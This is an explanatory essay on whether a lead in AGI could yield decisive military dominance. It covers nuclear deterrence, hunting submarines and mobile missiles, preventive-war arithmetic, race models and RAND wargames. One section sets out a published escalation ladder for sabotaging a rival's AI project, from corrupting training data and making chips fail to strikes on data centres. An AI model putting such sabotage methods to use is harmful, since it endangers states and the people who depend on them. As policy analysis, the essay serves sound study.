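A competent enemy avoids being predictable. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random loses a third of the rounds to any opponent, however clever. War offers more room for skill than that, but Weisiger argues that an AGI could at best identify the most promising gamble. The German attack through the Ardennes in 1940 was such a gamble, and would have been one even with a perfect planner. An AGI might also have blind spots, as current AI does, and an enemy would look for them.

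Weisiger also sees limits on how fast the leader could move. He expects opponents to answer AI-controlled drones with jamming and nets, as both armies do in Ukraine, and to concentrate their fire on whatever system is doing the most damage. The leader would have to replace its losses constantly, so its factories would limit how fast it could advance. In cyber operations, he argues, an AGI has no reliable way into a computer disconnected from every network. Stuxnet did get into such a site, but a state would have to do this many times to disable a whole country.

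Weisiger's argument is strong against an AGI that commands roughly today's weapons, but weaker against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the leader has weapons from decades in the future and factories that replace losses easily. Weisiger himself expects the gap to keep growing between armies that use AI well and those that do not. Nets and jammers work against drones the defender has seen before, but a defender facing several new kinds of weapon each year might not find a way to counter one before the next arrived.

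Weisiger's political objection, for which he cites Afghanistan and Iraq, applies even in that scenario. He doubts that any message, however well an AI composed it, could persuade people to act against their core interests, and he thinks suspicion of AI propaganda could harden resistance to an occupier.

CNAS adds that AGI could harm the state that has it. It describes five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. Three could directly strengthen the first state with AGI: faster growth, influence over information and new military capabilities. The other two, loss of control over the AI and political effects at home such as the strain of rapid social change, could each weaken it.

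CNAS also warns that AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight, so that neither government could tell when one of them had it. The leader would have trouble planning around its advantage because it would not know when the advantage began or how long it would last. Its rival would have to decide how to respond with no better information.

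## Nuclear retaliation and the responses open to a threatened rival

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a state with AGI could not safely invade one that can destroy some of the invader's cities. He uses the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, about 7 percent of America's, and a tiny economy compared with either. Its nuclear weapons still make invading it very dangerous for both countries.

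The threat of nuclear retaliation can make it too dangerous for the leader to impose terms, however large its edge. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon says, a conflict between major powers resembled a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the dispute.

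Fearon accepts that early users of AI might seize marginal territory, in some cases even from a nuclear-armed state. But they must be able to prevent retaliation to force a rival to concede something it would risk nuclear war to protect, such as the survival of its government.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a technological leader could prevent a rival's nuclear retaliation in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The leader could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or intercept the missiles in flight.

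### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. They estimate that the chance of one American land-based missile destroying a hardened silo rose from about 54 percent in 1985 to 74 percent in 2017, while the chance for a submarine-launched missile rose from 9 to 80 percent. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending and repeated the warning 17 years later.

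Accuracy matters most against silos, which don't move. An attacker has to find submarines and mobile launchers before it can strike them. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by low-frequency sound, and modern submarines make very little noise. According to Winter-Levy, submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, sensors that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar images of wakes. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors. But Winter-Levy thinks that watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have short endurance and a limited ability to communicate secretly. The rival could jam or sabotage the sensors, and play recordings of submarines through loudspeakers as decoys. Russia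 and China can also keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon passes on a suggestion that a country worried about detection at sea could put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Baikal or Superior.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. This is some evidence that a technological leader can hold a real advantage under water for years. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so tracking its submarines was not enough to disarm it.

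Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Decoys make the trucks even harder to find. Lieber and Press think radar satellites and drones have made such launchers much easier to find, especially in a small country like North Korea. But the attacker must also keep track of each launcher until a weapon reaches it, and a truck driving at 30 miles an hour can move 15 miles in the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

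### Undersea sensing at ten times the speed

In OpenAI's February 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040 the field would reach a level otherwise expected around 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Undersea sensing would already be about fifty years ahead of what the designers could have expected the submarine to face by the end of its life.

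They chose the example partly because some of the research already exists. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull makes, but current ones need intense cooling. Generative AI has shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make the sensors more practical at sea, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

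The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and it applies only to the science. The leader would still have to manufacture the sensors, spread them across the oceans and defend them. The rival could also use AI to design quieter submarines and better decoys. Still, the example shows how a sudden advance could upset the plans of a navy that buys submarines to last four decades. Winter-Levy cites a more conventional assessment by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

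### Command networks and missile defence

An attacker that used a cyberattack to disable the rival's command network would not have to search for individual weapons. Fearon proposes that the rival separate this network more strictly from all others and protect the remaining radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also points out that damage to a network is usually temporary. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored contact with its forces.

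Some states have prepared for losing contact altogether. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead.

Such measures can create new dangers. A state that believes AI threatens its command network may cut steps needed to launch a counterattack, according to *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis. That would make a disarming attack less likely to work, but the state would have less time to discover that a warning was false.

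Missile defence would have to stop any of the rival's warheads that survived the first attack. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A defence that stopped 95 percent of them would still let ten through. The rival can make interception harder by adding decoys or using missiles that change course unpredictably.

A threatened rival can also avoid missile defences. Fearon says worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. He also imagines a state smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's country in advance, the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

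### Everything at once, without a rehearsal

An attacker who finds most of a rival's nuclear weapons gains very little, because the few that survive could destroy several cities. The table shows an illustrative case in which the attacker must destroy 100 separate targets and the attack on each succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 100 |
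|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

In a real attack, failures would be correlated. A single error, such as mistaking decoys for launchers, could spare many weapons at once, and the attacker could not test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the operation's chance of success.

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and thinks doubt would hold the president back from attacking. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. A leader might then order an attack that had little chance of working, and the leading state would lose cities without having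 had a decisive advantage.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is more worried that such an attack might succeed if one side had a large lead in AI. The danger depends heavily on how fast AI improves, because most of the countermeasures assume that the rival notices the threat and has time to respond. Lalwani accepts that a very fast improvement in AI could change her conclusion. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrents, the rival might get no warning.

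Yet the rival does not need to match every advance. A new class of submarine takes decades, but within days or weeks a worried government can send more of its existing submarines to sea and start moving its launchers more often. To disarm the rival, the leader has to solve every part of the problem at the same time. A disarming attack is therefore unlikely during a lead of months, unless the leader makes several large breakthroughs at once and keeps them secret.

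### Fighting before falling behind

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent, or to become much weaker, may act before that happens. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. If one government thought the other was about to become capable of a disarming attack, that belief might cause a war even if such an attack were technically impossible.

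Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states usually have a reason to settle, because war harms both. But a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep a settlement after it becomes strong enough to demand a better one. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose winning a dispute is worth 100 points to either side. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, and war does 10 points of damage to each side. Fighting now is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 points to the declining state. If it waits, its chance of winning will fall to 20 percent. Waiting would lower its expected winnings by 30 points, three times the damage it would suffer in the war.

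The stronger rival might later offer more than 20 points to avoid a war of its own, but it would never offer more than 30, because fighting would then leave it better off. The declining state does better by fighting now. In general:

**fight now if: fall in the expected result of war > both sides' war costs combined**

Here 30 is greater than 20. A permanent settlement that gave the declining state 45 points and the rising state 55 would be better for both than war today. But once the rising state had an 80 percent chance of winning, it could expect 70 points from war, so it would have a strong incentive to break the deal.

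Nuclear weapons change the result by making war more destructive. If each side would lose 200 points in a war, fighting now is worth −150 to the declining state, so waiting is better even if it later loses all 100 points. The preventive-war proposals of the 1940s concerned a rival that did not yet have the bomb. Against a nuclear power today, a full war would make sense only to a government that valued what it would lose by waiting far more highly than in this example.

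A smaller attack, such as sabotage, might still look attractive, but the decision could depend on how a government estimates a fairly small risk of nuclear war. Suppose sabotage has a 30 percent chance of stopping the other side from pulling ahead. Since preserving the balance is worth 30 points, sabotage is worth 9 points on average. A 5 percent risk that it leads to a nuclear war, valued at −200 points, subtracts 10 points and more than cancels the gain.

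The expected loss from waiting also depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues consider a nation that is permanently behind. If AI improves gradually, that nation can tolerate its position and would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, the nation has a much stronger reason to attack first. A government that believes it has time to respond is less likely to risk an attack.

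China may not see itself as a declining state. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let the Americans get to AGI first, copy what they can and try to make better use of the technology. The lags of four to eight months measured in 2026 make this strategy plausible. A country that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to start a war, and an attack on American laboratories would interrupt the research it hopes to copy.

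### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect major powers to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each power would hold back from seeking dominance because it expected the others to sabotage its project. They claim that the leading AI powers are already in this standoff.

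In their scheme, a threatened state begins with espionage and might then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack data centres or power plants with cyber weapons, then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also argue that putting data centres deep underground would not solve the leader's problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and insiders or hackers could still get in.

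Both sides would have to be able to detect and sabotage each other's projects, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. Detection is difficult because satellites can spot a large data centre but not a new algorithm, and Pruet and colleagues note that outsiders might have no way to see an advance made inside a small data centre. The United States misjudged the progress of the Soviet bomb programme by years, even though it needed mines and factories.

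Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce the uncertainty, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, are sceptical of ordinary arms control for AI because civilian and military systems are often nearly identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets.

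Even a rival with perfect information would have to decide when to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, so he argues that no obvious threshold separates an acceptable project from a dangerous one. He also doubts the threat itself, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that an attacker needs to disable only the most advanced project, and might do it with a cyberattack. That reply is reasonable while the best models come from a few laboratories, but it is weaker if the developer keeps copies of its work elsewhere.

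Mazarr's objection to the nuclear analogy is harder to answer. He argues that mutual assured destruction held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas the sabotage proposal relies on striking first to enforce its rules. He fears that both governments would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and misread what they saw.

Progress in AI could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, a threatened rival could stop them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

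The proposal is more convincing as a way to slow the leader down. If the leader is seven months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months removes most of the lead, provided the saboteur keeps working at full speed. The leader would probably retaliate in kind, though, which would slow the saboteur's programme too.

### Surviving the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend almost the opposite of mutual vulnerability. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons as rivals create them. Their strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

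The two proposals conflict over data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, because protection would let a state pursue dominance without fear of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller want resilience, because an attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting. Resilience would reduce the danger of a surprise attack. But if a rival fears that American AI will make it defenceless, hardening the industry removes its easiest way to respond and could leave only more violent ones. Mazarr combines resilience with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes, although he admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

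Resilience is also expensive. Mueller acknowledges that a state pays for most defences before it knows whether it will need them, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. But resilience does not depend on recognising when a rival becomes dangerous. Dispersing missiles protects nuclear forces on the same principle, since it deters an attack whatever technology the attacker has.

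### When racing makes sense

RAND has also modelled the earlier choice of whether to race for AGI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. The first to develop AGI gets a benefit A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for risks such as loss of control or war. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates still has a chance x of being first, with x less than one half. Acceleration is always the better choice for each country if

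**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table gives the results for a low and a high cost. These values are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

| Cost c | Both at baseline | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 each | 77 for the faster, 53 for the slower | 65 each |
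| 20 | 70 each | 62 for the faster, 38 for the slower | 50 each |

When the cost is 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both then end up with 65 instead of the 70 they would get if both held back. When the cost is 20, each country does better by matching what it expects the other to do. Both could then agree to hold back, provided each could verify that the other was doing so.

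Nuclear deterrence affects this choice because it limits what the winner can do with AGI. If deterrence reduced the difference between A and B from 60 to 20, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 12 to 4. Holding back could then be stable even if accelerating brought a loss of only 5.

In a version with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any round, and both countries earn smaller returns from AI until it does. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far off and the slower pace brings better returns in the meantime. Cooperation is hardest when both governments think AGI is close, which is also when they would most want to avoid an accident.

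Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may face different costs or see the same risks differently, and that the second country may benefit from the first one's work. The model also treats war as part of a fixed cost rather than a choice, so a country losing the race cannot respond with sabotage.

### How advisers respond when they believe in a first-mover advantage

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior advisers to the American president. They examine a crisis, debate options from their staffs and recommend what the president should do, in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots".

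The participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for direct government support. The participants have to judge whether each claim is credible.

Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, faster than normal government procedures allow. They also more seriously considered options that would help American AI, even if these made a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about unsafe AI threatening humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

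The exercises show how people reason when they accept the scenario's assumptions. They do not predict what would happen, and six runs of one scenario are too few to estimate how often real officials would choose each response. The participants were also advising an American president, so the exercises provide little evidence of how a Chinese government would react to an American lead.

Participants in another scenario, "Robot Insurgency", reached a conclusion closer to Frelinger and Mueller's. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that these participants considered it crucial to build defences before a crisis began, including tougher infrastructure, a detailed response plan and teams that could quickly analyse AI and cyber incidents. In "Two Moonshots", participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage.
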